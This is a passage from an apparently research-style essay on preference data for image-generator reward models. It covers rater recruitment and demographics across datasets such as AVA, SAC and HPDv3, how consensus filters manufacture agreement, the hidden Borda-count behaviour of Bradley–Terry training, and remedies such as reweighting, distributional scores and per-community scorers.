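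If raters in different countries preferred different faces, their choices would partly cancel out in a pooled dataset, which would limit the damage. But a bias they all share produces consistent labels, so tuning pushes every face in the same direction.

### Do people agree more about technical faults?

Technical faults are the most promising candidates for a single score. Like the key in Hume's barrel, a sixth finger, a garbled street sign or a shadow on the wrong side of a tree is something people can check for. A careful rater who notices the fault can show it to the others, who will probably change their minds. A majority vote can therefore be a poor way to label faults, because two of three raters may overlook a sixth finger that the third correctly spotted.

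The evidence on this is mixed. Goree and colleagues found that new participants were more likely to agree with the old scores when two photographs differed more in their ratings for motion blur. But the same was true of colour harmony and interesting content, which are matters of taste. Differences in lighting or depth of field had no clear effect on agreement. The ImageReward annotators, whose instructions stressed fidelity and match to the prompt, still disagreed on about a third of pairs.

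These results don't establish that people agree more about technical quality in general. A better study would have the same people rate the same images twice for technical quality and twice for liking, then compare the beholder index for the two questions. The wording of the questions would probably affect the result. "Which image has higher quality?" lets raters count anything they like about a picture, while "Does either hand have the wrong number of fingers?" leaves little room for taste.

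Even what counts as a technical fault depends on what the picture is for. Hume thought we should judge a work by how well it achieves its purpose. Blur that ruins a passport photograph may be right for a picture of a racing cyclist, so a single score for technical faults has to take the prompt into account.

### Verdicts

The three tests give a different answer for each kind of judgment. The confidence column shows how likely each answer is to stay the same given better evidence.

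| Judgment | Verdict | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical defects | Single score | People can check most faults, and few users want them unless the prompt implies them | Moderate |
| Curvature and symmetry | Single score, with a small weight | Preferences for curved objects and symmetrical faces appear in several cultures but are weak, and symmetry can spoil a landscape | Moderate for curvature, low for symmetry |
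| Single hues | Group score | People in ten industrialised or widely connected countries mostly agree, but the Himba, Yali and Hadza have other favourites | Moderate |
| Colour pairings | Personal score | Countries agree only weakly, and ratings within countries are also inconsistent | Low |
| Complexity | Personal score | People in the same country prefer different amounts of detail | Moderate to high |
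| Facial attractiveness | Leave out, unless the prompt asks for it | People largely agree, but the preference distorts judgments of quality and can override the prompt | High |
| Landscapes | Single score | Individuals agree more about landscapes than about buildings or art | Moderate, and low for small-scale societies |
| Composition | Group score | East Asians and North Americans have preferred different framing, but habits change over time | Low |
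| Abstract art | Personal score | Private taste was almost three times as large as shared taste in Vienna | Moderate to high |
| Portrayal of a community | Group score from the community shown | Its members can recognise errors and insults that outsiders miss | Moderate, mainly on ethical grounds |

A reward model doesn't have a separate control for each row, so developers can act on these verdicts by choosing who rates which images, changing the questions they ask raters, or correcting the finished score. Some pictures also fall under several rows. For example, an abstract painting with a torn-looking edge might need a single score for the accidental fault and a personal score for everything else.

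Whether judgments of single hues can share one score depends on who uses the product. If nearly all users live in countries like the ten in the study, one group score covers them and works much like a single score for everyone. That score should still apply to colours in context.

Low agreement between countries on colour pairings is not enough to justify group scores, because some of the disagreement may be noise, and training ten models on noise would not help users. A personal score is better only if a user's choices prove stable. Until then, the developer could keep a weak shared default that rejects the unnatural colour shifts that both Japanese and Portuguese viewers disliked in paintings.

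Judgments about landscapes as a subject pass the tests better than judgments about landscape styles, so a reward model can apply the single score more reliably to a photograph of a valley than to a painting of one. Even photographs call for caution, because some indigenous communities preferred the densest vegetation.

When an image portrays a community, the relevant group is the people portrayed, whoever is looking at it. For the prompt "a wedding in Lagos", raters elsewhere might agree on the image that best fits what they imagine, while people from Lagos would see that the clothes are wrong or that the scene makes a prosperous family look poor. If none of the raters were from Lagos, the outsiders' agreement would pass the group test. Including people from Lagos fixes that omission, but they won't all agree either. A wealthy family and a market trader may want different weddings shown,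 and if only the wealthy family rates the images, Bourdieu's objection applies within the community too.

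## Recruiting raters: how image datasets compare

A developer who wants people from Lagos to judge a picture of a Lagos wedding needs a dataset that includes raters from Lagos and identifies their judgments. Few image datasets do either. Most dataset builders recruited whoever was easiest to reach and did not publish where those raters live.

### Twelve datasets

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor was trained on three sets of ratings. The oldest, Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), contains about 255,000 photographs and the votes they received on DPChallenge, a photography competition website (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012). Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) contains images that volunteers generated and rated through a Discord bot. LAION-Logos contains ratings of images with text in them. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the history of all three in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image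 Quality Assessment*, and found LAION-Logos only through an unlisted video on LAION's Discord server.

Five more datasets supplied training data for the reward models introduced earlier: Pick-a-Pic (PickScore), ImageRewardDB (ImageReward), MHP (MPS), HPDv2 (Human Preference Score v2) and HPDv3 (HPSv3). *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes HPDv2's annotators.

The remaining four datasets keep each person's ratings separate. PARA covers photographs and LAPIS covers artworks. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAMELA, which covers AI-generated art and photography and was built to train a personal score. TASTE, from the paper of the same name (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), covers AI-generated graphic design.

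| Dataset | How builders found raters | Number of raters | Where raters live | Ratings | Question | Identity and demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | Photography contest site | "Hundreds", no exact total | Not reported | 78–549 per photo, average 210 | Score from 1 to 10 in a themed contest | Neither |
| SAC | Discord bot in AI art communities | 294 | No survey; probably mostly US and Europe | 1.2 per image | Aesthetic quality, 1 to 10 | No demographics |
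| LAION-Logos | LAION volunteers | 18 | Not reported | 1.5 per image | Aesthetic quality, 1 to 10 | Not reported |
| Pick-a-Pic | Social media | 4,375 | Not reported | 1 per pair | Which image do you prefer? | Anonymous IDs, no demographics reported |
| ImageRewardDB | Annotation company | Not reported | Not reported | 1 ranking per prompt | Rank by fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt | Education totals only |
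| HPDv2 | Contract workers | 57 | Not reported | 1 ranking per training prompt, 10 per test prompt | Rank by preference | Totals for age, gender and education |
| MHP | Crowdsourced team | 198 | Not reported | 3 per pair | Score aesthetics, detail, match and overall quality | Not reported |
| HPDv3 | Crowdsourcing company | Not reported | Not reported | 9–19 per pair | Which image do you prefer, all things considered? | Totals for age and gender |
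| PARA | — | 438 | — | About 25 per photo | — | Both |
| LAPIS | — | 552 | — | About 24 per artwork | — | Both |
| PAMELA | Online rating platform | 205 | Nationality recorded, breakdown not reported | 15 per image | Slider from "bad" to "excellent" | Both |
| TASTE | Network of creative professionals | 10 | Eight named countries | 5 per pair | Which design is better on a given criterion? | Coded identity, group demographics |

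The rows for PARA and LAPIS come from a comparison table by Maerten and colleagues, and a dash means that table gives no figure. The LAPIS figures are probably sound, because Maerten also led that project and the totals are consistent. The PARA figures are less certain. The table lists about 9.7 million ratings for 31,220 photographs, which is too many for 25 ratings per photograph unless answers to several questions are counted separately.

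Comparison tables of this kind often contain mistakes. The same table lists 255,000 ratings for AVA, but that is the number of photographs. With 210 votes per photograph, the true total is about 54 million. Zhu and colleagues write that one annotator judged each training pair in HPDv3, while Ma and colleagues, who built the dataset, report 9 to 19. Wu and colleagues list the HPDv2 annotators as "Expert" in their comparison table, but their text describes average annotators with no special training in art.

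A dataset's image count can also overstate how many images were rated. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* lists over 238,000 images and 176,000 ratings for SAC, but only about 146,000 images have a rating because some have several.

### Hobby sites

A contest site gives researchers many practised raters at almost no cost. AVA has an average of 210 votes per photograph, enough to measure how much opinions vary as well as their average. But recruiting from a contest site selects for people who enjoy photography contests and can use an English-language site. The votes date from 2002 to 2012, when less than a third of the world's population was online. Taylor and colleagues infer that most voters were Western, which is likely, although nobody surveyed them.

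Voters on such a site also choose what to vote on, and their choices reflect their interests. Of the five contests with the most votes per image, four had nudes or lingerie as their theme.

The contest format also changes what a score means. Voters judged how well a photograph fitted a theme such as "Skyscape", so a 6 in one contest doesn't mean the same as a 6 in another. Murray and colleagues found that photographs in the "Despair" and "Fear" contests averaged about 4.8, among the lowest of any contest. A model trained on the raw scores could learn to score gloomy pictures low, even when a user has asked for one.

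According to Taylor and colleagues, the members of DPChallenge never consented to the use of their photographs or votes in a dataset.

### AI enthusiasts

People who already make AI images will often rate them for free, and they consent more clearly. SAC's volunteers, for example, agreed to release their images and ratings to the public. But a few enthusiasts usually give most of the ratings. In SAC, the 50 most active people gave 87.4% of them, about 3,000 each.

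A simple formula shows how much this concentration matters. If rater $j$ gives a share $w_j$ of all ratings, the effective number of raters is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

When everyone contributes equally, this equals the actual number of raters. For SAC it can't be higher than about 65, even if the work was split evenly within the top 50 and within the other 244. SAC's 294 raters therefore give it no more variety than about 65 equally active raters would.

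SAC's documentation describes its participants as largely WEIRD and mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, and warns that their feedback will lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Caldas Vianna's *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* argues more generally that a rating site can be open to everyone and still attract mainly people who already like synthetic images and know where to vote.

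These small groups had a lot of influence. LAION trained an early aesthetic predictor on only 4,000 images rated through the SAC bot, then used it to score about 5.5 billion images. The later predictor, which gives higher scores to realistic landscapes, city views and portraits, used all three datasets. 40% of its training images came from SAC and LAION-Logos, where a typical image has only one rating. The predictor learned from each image's average score, so one enthusiast's opinion of an image carried as much weight as the average of 210 votes on a photograph.

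Pick-a-Pic drew on a wider public. Kirstain and colleagues advertised their app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and asked users to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. They initially limited each person to 1,000 judgments, which prevents the most extreme concentration of judgments among a few users. They also banned people who clicked unreasonably fast. The training set averages 133 judgments per user.

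Users judge images for their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, but different people almost never judge the same pair. If a user in Jakarta and a user in Berlin choose differently, they may have different tastes or may have asked for different things. A country with few users also contributes few prompts, so the reward model learns little about what pictures people there want or how they judge them.

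### Hired annotators

Companies can hire people to judge large numbers of images on a schedule and to a common standard. Four of the datasets recruited their annotators this way: ImageRewardDB, HPDv2, MHP and HPDv3. None of them reports where its annotators live.

Where demographics are available, they show that most annotators were young. In HPDv3, 88.95% of annotators were aged 18 to 40, and the largest group was 21 to 30. In HPDv2, 50 of the 57 annotators were 35 or younger. Ma and colleagues present the youth of HPDv3's annotators as an advantage because it captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". That may suit a clothing company, but people over 50 preferred more complex websites than younger people did, and few people of that age rated images for either dataset.

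Xu and colleagues report that 95.8% of ImageRewardDB's annotators had at least a college-level education. The prompts were in English with machine translations into Chinese, and the instructions discuss what people consider inappropriate "in the Chinese cultural environment". The instructions also suggested that annotators look up unfamiliar Western references and artists' names, or judge the image as a whole without them. Some annotators therefore ranked images after partly guessing what the prompt meant.

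The instructions also treat a custom as a technical standard. They list a person eating noodles by hand as an example of low fidelity, alongside a unicorn with several horns. Raters can spot the extra horns without knowing anything about a culture, but whether people eat a given dish with their hands depends on where they are. A reward model trained under such rules could penalise an accurate picture of a meal.

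Hired pools can be small for the amount of data they produce. In HPDv2's training set, 50 annotators ranked 107,515 groups of four images, an average of about 2,150 groups per annotator. Only one person ranked each group, so the training data can't show whether a surprising choice reflects unusual taste or a mistaken click.

### Panels and professional networks

An online panel gives a researcher more control than the other recruitment routes do, because the researcher can choose participants by nationality, age or other characteristics before the work begins. It still selects for people with an internet connection, spare time and a willingness to do short online tasks. The ten-country study of shapes and colours used an online panel.

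Among the image datasets, PAMELA comes closest to this. It used a platform called Mabyduck, which recorded each person's age, gender and nationality. Participants rated an average of 365 images each, considering how beautiful each image was, how much they liked it and how drawn to it they felt. The paper doesn't report participants' pay or break them down by nationality, and the fact that nationality was recorded doesn't mean raters were recruited by it. If 205 people came evenly from ten countries, each country would have about 20, too few to also measure differences within a country.

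TASTE is more open about its raters. Zhu and colleagues recruited ten designers through Contra, a professional network, and name the countries where these designers worked: the United States, Portugal, Italy, France, Spain, Pakistan, Armenia and Jordan. They also interviewed designers before settling on the criteria, so the questions reflect how designers think about their work. But all ten work mainly in English and have a record of commercial success. With ten people in eight countries, a difference between Pakistan and Portugal might reflect only the individual tastes of two designers.

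None of these routes reaches people who are rarely online. Caldas Vianna calls for ratings from the Global South, from people in marginalised cultures and from people who don't use computers. Collecting those ratings would require local interviewers, printed images and more money per judgment, as in the research with the Hadza and the Himba.

### Entry tests

Companies that hire annotators usually test them first, but the tests measure different things. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues compared applicants' answers with those of the researchers and other annotators, and rejected people whose agreement was low. They then built the reward model's test set from the answers of annotators who agreed more with the researchers. ImageReward's reported accuracy therefore measures how well it predicts the judgments of people selected twice for agreeing with the researchers.

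Zhang and colleagues disqualified anyone whose trial answers for MHP were very different from the majority's, which reduced their team from 210 to 198. Wu and colleagues tested applicants by having them rank 300 groups of images, and hired 61% of the applicants. Someone whose answers differed from the checkers' could still be hired by explaining them well. This rule gives a person with unusual taste a better chance than Zhang's does, provided that the checker finds the explanation convincing.

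HPDv3 used a stricter test. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, and each applicant had to match their answers on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. The artists themselves reached 80% agreement. If that means the average artist sided with the majority on 80% of pairs, we can calculate how often different kinds of applicant would pass, treating the 20 answers as independent:

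| Applicant | Expected match with the artists | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0.6% |
| Careful, but often has a different taste | 65% | 12% |
| Typical artist from the reference group | 80% | 63% |
| Shares the artists' taste on 90% of pairs, but clicks at random on a quarter of them | 80% | 63% |
| Careful, and shares the artists' taste on 90% of pairs | 90% | 96% |

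The test is excellent at stopping people who click at random. But it would also reject more than a third of the artists who set the answers, and a careless person who shares the artists' taste is more likely to pass than a careful one who doesn't. Ma and colleagues don't report where the artists came from, but if they were mainly from one country, the test would tend to remove applicants from places where tastes differ. Recruiting worldwide would then do little good, because the test would filter out much of the variety it brought in.

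### How a consensus filter creates agreement

Ma and colleagues also filtered the pairs. They set a threshold of 90% agreement between annotators and used only pairs with a confidence score above 95% to train HPSv3. A rule like this, which drops training examples when raters disagree too much, is a consensus filter.

Suppose 80% of a pool prefers image A and 20% prefers image B. The 90% agreement threshold excludes this pair from training about nine times out of ten, but the pair can pass by chance, depending on who votes. If nine people judge it, all nine have to agree, which happens 13% of the time. With 19 people, at least 18 have to agree, which happens 8% of the time.

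These figures assume that the rule counts votes. Ma and colleagues don't explain how they calculated confidence, and in one of their examples a pair with eight votes out of nine received a confidence of 0.98. If eight out of nine is enough, the 80–20 pair survives 44% of the time.

If only 5% prefer B, the pair passes the 90% threshold 63% of the time with nine raters and 75% of the time with 19, and A is labeled as better. The training data therefore rarely contains a minority's preference, because the filter drops pairs when the minority is large enough to cause disagreement, and the majority outvotes smaller minorities.

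Filtering out pairs with low agreement makes the remaining data look like consensus. Suppose raters agree 95% of the time on half of the pairs in a dataset and 65% on the other half, for an average of 80%. Removing the second half raises the average to 95%, even though the raters' judgments haven't changed.

Builders of older datasets did the same thing more openly. According to Murray and colleagues, the builders of CUHK started with 60,000 photographs and kept only the top and bottom tenth by average score. For another dataset, CUHKPQ, at least eight of ten viewers had to agree on whether a photograph was of high or low quality. Computer models soon classified the CUHK photographs with over 90% accuracy. Murray and colleagues concluded that the datasets had become too easy, and kept ambiguous photographs in AVA.

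Their analysis also suggests that the photographs a consensus filter removes, those that divide voters, tend to be unconventional in subject or technique. One entry for a contest called "Faceless" had an average score near the middle of the scale and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Many voters found it funny, and others may have found it rude. A reward model that never trains on such pictures will still have to score them, using what it learned from more conventional ones.

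Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2, and conclude that their dataset is better constructed. The filter probably didn't produce the higher figure, because pairs that had all passed a 90% threshold would average more than 76.5%. But the entry test could have raised it by selecting people with similar tastes. The images could also have raised it, because HPDv3 covers a wider range of quality, from old generators to selected photographs, and its pairs may have been easier to judge. In HPDv2, annotators agreed 65.2% of the time when comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion, and 93.1% when comparing the newer version with GLIDE, a much weaker generator.

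Only about 43% of HPSv3's 1.5 million training pairs passed through the filter. A separate model selected another 16% from HPDv2, and the rest came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageRewardDB and the choices of people using Midjourney, a commercial generator. Some disputed preferences therefore still reached HPSv3, mostly as single votes from people who use image generators.

### Careless answers or different tastes

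A developer can defend the filter by arguing that many disagreements are worthless. Annotators get tired, misread prompts and click too quickly. In both examples of judged pairs that Ma and colleagues give, the fastest annotator took about a second, barely long enough to see both images. Training a model on such answers would teach it noise, and the people who gave them lose nothing if the developer discards them.

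This is a good argument for removing careless answers, but the filter can't identify them. A pair can split 80–20 because 80% of people firmly prefer A and 20% firmly prefer B, or because everyone prefers A but answers at random 40% of the time, which gives B half of those answers. With one vote per person, the two cases look identical, though a developer should keep the disagreement in the first and remove it in the second.

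Asking the same people again distinguishes the two pools. If everyone in the first pool has a firm preference, they will all repeat their choice. In the second pool, a person picks A twice 64% of the time and B twice 4% of the time, so only 68% of choices will match the first round. Real pools will usually lie somewhere between these extremes, and the repeat rate shows roughly where.

Rater identities provide a second way to check whether minority votes reflect a different taste or random error. If the minority has a different taste, the same people should vote together on similar pairs, and they may share a country, an age group or a profession. Random errors should come from different people each time. A dataset that stores only vote counts for each image can't support this check, however many raters it has.

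Zhu and colleagues checked whether the ratings in TASTE were just random by calculating how much five random raters would agree. The designers agreed more than that on all nine criteria, by at least two of three measures. Their agreement was moderate, close to that of people ranking sushi or films. Typography and spatial accuracy carried about twice as much signal as colour harmony. These results rule out pure guessing, but without repeat judgments they don't show how much of the remaining disagreement is stable.

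The better filter removes answers that raters change when they see the same pair again, and keeps consistent answers even if other raters disagree. It costs more because some of the budget pays for repeat judgments, but careful raters with unusual taste can pass it.

### A recruitment specification

Recruitment should start from a list of the communities that will use the generator or appear in its pictures. A developer should recruit the same number of people in each, say 200, even if one community has only 5% of the users, because the precision of each estimate depends on how many people take part. The developer can adjust the weights later. Within each community, quotas for age, gender, education, and urban or rural residence keep the sample from consisting mostly of students. Some raters should be people who never use image generators.

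All communities should judge a common set of image pairs. Forty people per community is a reasonable minimum for each pair, enough to estimate the share who prefer one image to within about 15 percentage points. Three people are too few for a useful estimate, because the share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Limiting how many pairs each person judges prevents a small group from outweighing everyone else, as 50 enthusiasts did in SAC.

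Native speakers should write the question in each language, and another person should translate it back to check it. The English version of HPDv3's instructions, for example, asks people to consider "chipping" alongside artistry and aesthetics, which is probably a mistranslation. A short pilot in which people explain what they think the question means would catch such errors. Questions about liking should be separate from questions about faults. People in each community should write some of the prompts, and raters need a way to say they don't recognise what a prompt refers to, so they don't have to guess.

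To measure consistency, each person can judge 300 pairs and then see 30 of them again a week later, with left and right swapped. Someone who clicks at random has about a 5% chance of repeating at least 20 of the 30 choices, while someone who repeats 80% of their choices in the long run has about a 97% chance. A cut-off of 20 would work as an entry test that doesn't depend on anyone else's taste. Swapping the sides also catches people who always click on the left. The 30 pairs should include some with a clear difference in appeal, because even careful people change their minds about close ones. The noise test uses the same repeats.

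The dataset should store each vote separately, with a random code for the rater, the time taken to vote and the rater's broad demographic group. Country, first language, age band, education and art training are usually enough. More detail could identify someone from a small community, so builders should publish only broad categories and get raters' consent for exactly what they release.

Pay affects who takes part and how carefully they work. Hourly pay gives people less reason to rush than pay per rating, and the rate has to be high enough locally to attract people with jobs and families. Bonuses should never depend on agreement with the majority, because raters who lose money for unusual answers will start guessing what others like. In Vienna, people who estimated others' taste in abstract paintings gave noisier ratings than those who reported their own. Zhu and colleagues paid their designers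 about $90 an hour, or roughly 60 cents per comparison.

Ordinary raters would cost less. The TASTE designers spent about 24 seconds on each comparison. At that speed, each rater would need 2.2 hours for 330 comparisons, and 1,000 raters across five communities would need 2,200 hours. Paying them an average of $15 an hour would cost $33,000, before platform fees, translation and any work with people who are offline. The developer would get 1,500 pairs, each with 40 judgments from every community. That is too few to train a large reward model from scratch, but it would show which kinds of picture the communities disagree about, and the developer could spend the rest of the annotation budget on those.

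## Combining ratings that disagree

Training a reward model settles disagreements between its raters without the developer having to decide whose preference wins. The Bradley–Terry formula turns any mixture of votes into scores, but those scores still depend on who voted. Developers can change the result by weighting the votes, predicting more than an average, or using more than one score.

### What pooling does

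Take two images, X and Y, for the same prompt, and two groups of raters with invented preferences. In group A, 60% of people prefer X. In group B, 90% prefer Y. If group A casts 70% of the votes and group B 30%, the share of choices that X wins is

$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.1=0.45$$

The formula then gives X a reward 0.20 lower than Y's. If group A casts 90% of the votes, X wins 55% of the choices and its reward is 0.20 higher than Y's, although nobody's taste has changed.

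As with warm and cool light, a generator that always picks the highest-scoring picture produces nearly uniform results even when the gap in scores is small. Suppose it draws several candidates, each equally likely to resemble X or Y, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The result resembles Y 94% of the time with four candidates and 99.9% of the time with ten. Users would rarely see anything like X, even though almost half of the raters' choices favoured it.

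### A hidden voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this kind of training does with more than two options. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was. They proved that training then ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. An image's Borda count is its average chance of beating another image:

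$$B(a)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\text{ preferred to }b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of images. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that each image can have any score. Training adjusts the scores until each image's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. A higher predicted win rate requires a higher score, so ranking the images by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

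In another invented example, raters compare a vivid picture of a street market, a muted one, and a slightly blurred copy of the muted one. Everyone prefers the sharp muted picture to its blurred copy. The vivid picture is the favourite of 55% of raters and the least favourite of the other 45%.

| Picture | Beats vivid | Beats muted | Beats blurred copy | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
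| Muted | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Blurred copy | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers the vivid picture to each of the others, but the muted picture gets the highest score because it beats its own copy by a wide margin. Without the copy, the vivid picture would come first.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey later work on this problem, most of it about language models. They note that Borda count favours options that nearly everyone finds acceptable, which can put bland options ahead of distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. If developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training, the vivid picture comes first instead, because training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A consensus filter set at 90% would keep only the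 comparison between the muted picture and its copy, so the reward model would get no training data on the vivid one.

Near-copies are common in generated data because a generator often produces many versions of the same idea. One remedy in the survey gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, but its results depend on how the developer measures closeness. A network trained on few pictures from a region might place two distinct local styles of dress close together, and the remedy would then treat them as near-copies.

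The assumption that each image can have any score also fails for real reward models, because they calculate scores from features that many images share. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one option above another that every rater prefers. As an extreme example, suppose a model could use only brightness. If people usually chose the brighter of two pictures, the model would give a high score to a badly overexposed photograph that every rater had rejected.

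Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can also reward dishonest voting. If the 55% who love the vivid picture falsely claimed to prefer the blurred copy to the sharp one, the vivid picture would win with 55%, ahead of the copy with 50% and the muted picture with 45%. Paid annotators who judge thousands of unrelated images have little reason to try this, but an organised group of users on an open rating app might.

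The voting rule does no harm in some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that training ranks options by how much people like them on average, provided that individual departures from the average have the same spread for every option. But some images divide people more than others. For example, the bull terrier divided them more than the farm did. No method can always recover average liking from anonymous choices, however many there are, because a choice doesn't show how strongly the person felt. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that when there are at least two types of user, an algorithm can't reliably learn the ranking by average reward without information about the raters. Several of the remedies below therefore require storing a code for each rater.

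### Reweighting the votes

If the dataset records which group each rater belongs to, the developer can correct the mixture. Each vote from group $g$ gets the weight

$$w_g=\frac{q_g}{p_g}$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of the votes and $q_g$ is its share of the target population. Training multiplies the penalty for each vote by its weight. Suppose group A casts 90% of the votes but makes up only 70% of users. Its votes get a weight of 0.78 and group B's get a weight of 3. X's share of the weighted vote falls from 55% to 45%, the same as in a pool with the right mixture.

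Large weights make the result less precise. The formula for the effective number of raters also works for weighted votes, and in this example 1,000 votes count as about 690. If a community makes up 20% of users but casts only 1% of the votes, each of its votes gets a weight of 20, and 10,000 votes count as about 2,150. The community's 100 votes carry a fifth of the total weight, so a few careless raters could change the scores. If a community cast no votes, weighting cannot correct for its absence.

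The developer also has to choose the target population. Weighting by current users would entrench an imbalance, because a generator that suits group A will attract more people from group A.

Ratings need weights even when there are many raters. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (Chen, Strafforello and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict ratings from demographic groups absent from the training data, using the photographs in PARA and the artworks in LAPIS. The correlation between the predictions and the new group's average ratings ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for photographs and from 0.29 to 0.75 for artworks, depending on the group and the model. Groups differed most clearly by education and little by gender.

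Chen and colleagues conclude that an average rating still reflects the tastes of the people who were averaged. That is very likely true, but some of the low correlations may come from noise. People with only primary education supplied 0.9% of the LAPIS data, so there are few of their ratings to average for each artwork.

### Predicting disagreement

Reweighting still gives each image one number, so a picture that everyone finds acceptable can get the same score as one that people love or hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores instead. In one version, the model gives each image a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the probability of a choice is

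$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the better-liked image wins 92% of the time. With spreads of 2, it wins only 64% of the time. Training finds the means and spreads that make the raters' actual choices most probable. HPSv3 already uses a bell curve for each image, but Ma and colleagues filtered out many of the disagreements that could have taught it where the curve should be wide.

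The same model gives a measure of how much raters agree across a whole dataset:

$$r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+\operatorname{E}(\sigma^2)}$$

With the Vienna variances, the square of the correlation limit for a perfect single score would be about 0.50 for faces and 0.19 for abstract paintings.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued an option at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the people valued it at twice its number and half at zero. Ordinary training followed the Borda count, while the new method correctly predicted a wide spread of values from 0.8 upwards. People's tastes in pictures are much less tidy, so this test shows only that the method can work when the disagreement has a simple pattern.

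A developer could use the spread to avoid images that some people hate, for example by ranking images by the 10th percentile of their ratings, $\mu-1.28\sigma$. An image with a mean of 5.5 and a spread of 2 scores 2.9, and one with a mean of 5 and a spread of 0.5 scores 4.4. This makes sense for a poster in a hospital corridor, but in a tool for private use it would push the generator towards blandness again.

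Showing several different images is often a better response to disagreement. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that trains a small ensemble of reward functions so that the share scoring each option higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the example with a 70/30 pool, 45% of the functions would score X higher. The generator could use a randomly chosen function for each image. If it shows one image, users with the same mix of tastes as the pool get the kind they prefer 50.5% of the time, compared with 55% if it always shows Y. If it shows four, 94% of users see at least one image of the kind they prefer, compared with 55% if all four are versions of Y.

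Maximal lotteries, which the same survey covers, also mix options. They help when majority preferences form a cycle, such as when most people prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P. With only X and Y, a maximal lottery always shows Y, the majority's choice, so it doesn't protect group A.

Ratings can vary widely because of careless clicks as well as differences in taste, so developers still need repeat judgments. The formula also treats the two images' scores as independent, although someone who dislikes one neon street scene will probably dislike another.

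### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer might instead try to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. If $s$ is the share of images that resemble X, and $U_g(s)$ is how often members of group $g$ get the kind they prefer, the aim is

$$\max_s\ \min_g\ U_g(s)$$

In the example, $U_A=0.4+0.2s$ and $U_B=0.9-0.8s$. The two are equal at $s=0.5$, where both groups get what they prefer half the time. Moving from always showing Y ($s=0$) to this mix raises group A's satisfaction from 40% to 50% but cuts group B's from 90% to 50%.

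That is a poor bargain. The rule ignores the fact that group A is divided and can't do better than 60% with any single choice. A fairer version compares each group with the best result it could have had, which is 60% for A and 90% for B, and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. The answer is then $s=0.2$, where both groups fall 16 points short. The table compares the methods for users of whom 70% belong to group A:

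| Method | Images like X | Group A satisfied | Group B satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score from a 90/10 pool | 100% | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| Single score, reweighted to 70/30 | 0% | 40% | 90% | 55% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Smallest largest shortfall | 20% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| One score per group | 100% for A, 0% for B | 60% | 90% | 69% |

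*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* treats the groups' preferences as separate goals and looks for Pareto-optimal solutions, in which no group can gain unless another loses. This rules out an image if both groups prefer an available alternative. It can't settle a direct conflict, since every mixture of X and Y in the example is Pareto-optimal.

These methods also need enough data to identify the worst-off group. If a dataset has 20 small groups, the one that seems worst off may just have noisier ratings. When nobody has recorded which group each rater belongs to, one comparison per rater isn't enough to detect disagreement between groups. Halpern and colleagues explain that a population in which everyone is indifferent gives the same 50–50 result as one in which two halves strongly disagree. Two comparisons per rater can be enough to distinguish these cases, under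 certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

### Group scores and a community's voice

Using one score per group avoids the compromise, but each group then has less training data. A common solution is to start from a general model and learn a correction:

$$r_g(x)=r_0(x)+d_g(x)$$

Here $r_0$ is the general score for image $x$ and $d_g$ is the adjustment for group $g$. Fine-tuning an existing model on a group's ratings works similarly.

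*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) tests what a model can learn from a few hundred ratings. The researchers worked with three disability organisations: one in Kenya for people with vision impairments, one in Kenya for people of short stature, and one in the United States for little people. Each had already collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear. The researchers used descriptions of those photographs as prompts for three image generators. One designated lead from each organisation then rated about 300 of the resulting images from 1 to 5, and the researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model on each lead's ratings.

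To test these Community Scorers, the same leads rated 90 to 120 new images per community, made from more general prompts such as "A blind person cooking." The table gives Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

| Scoring model | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
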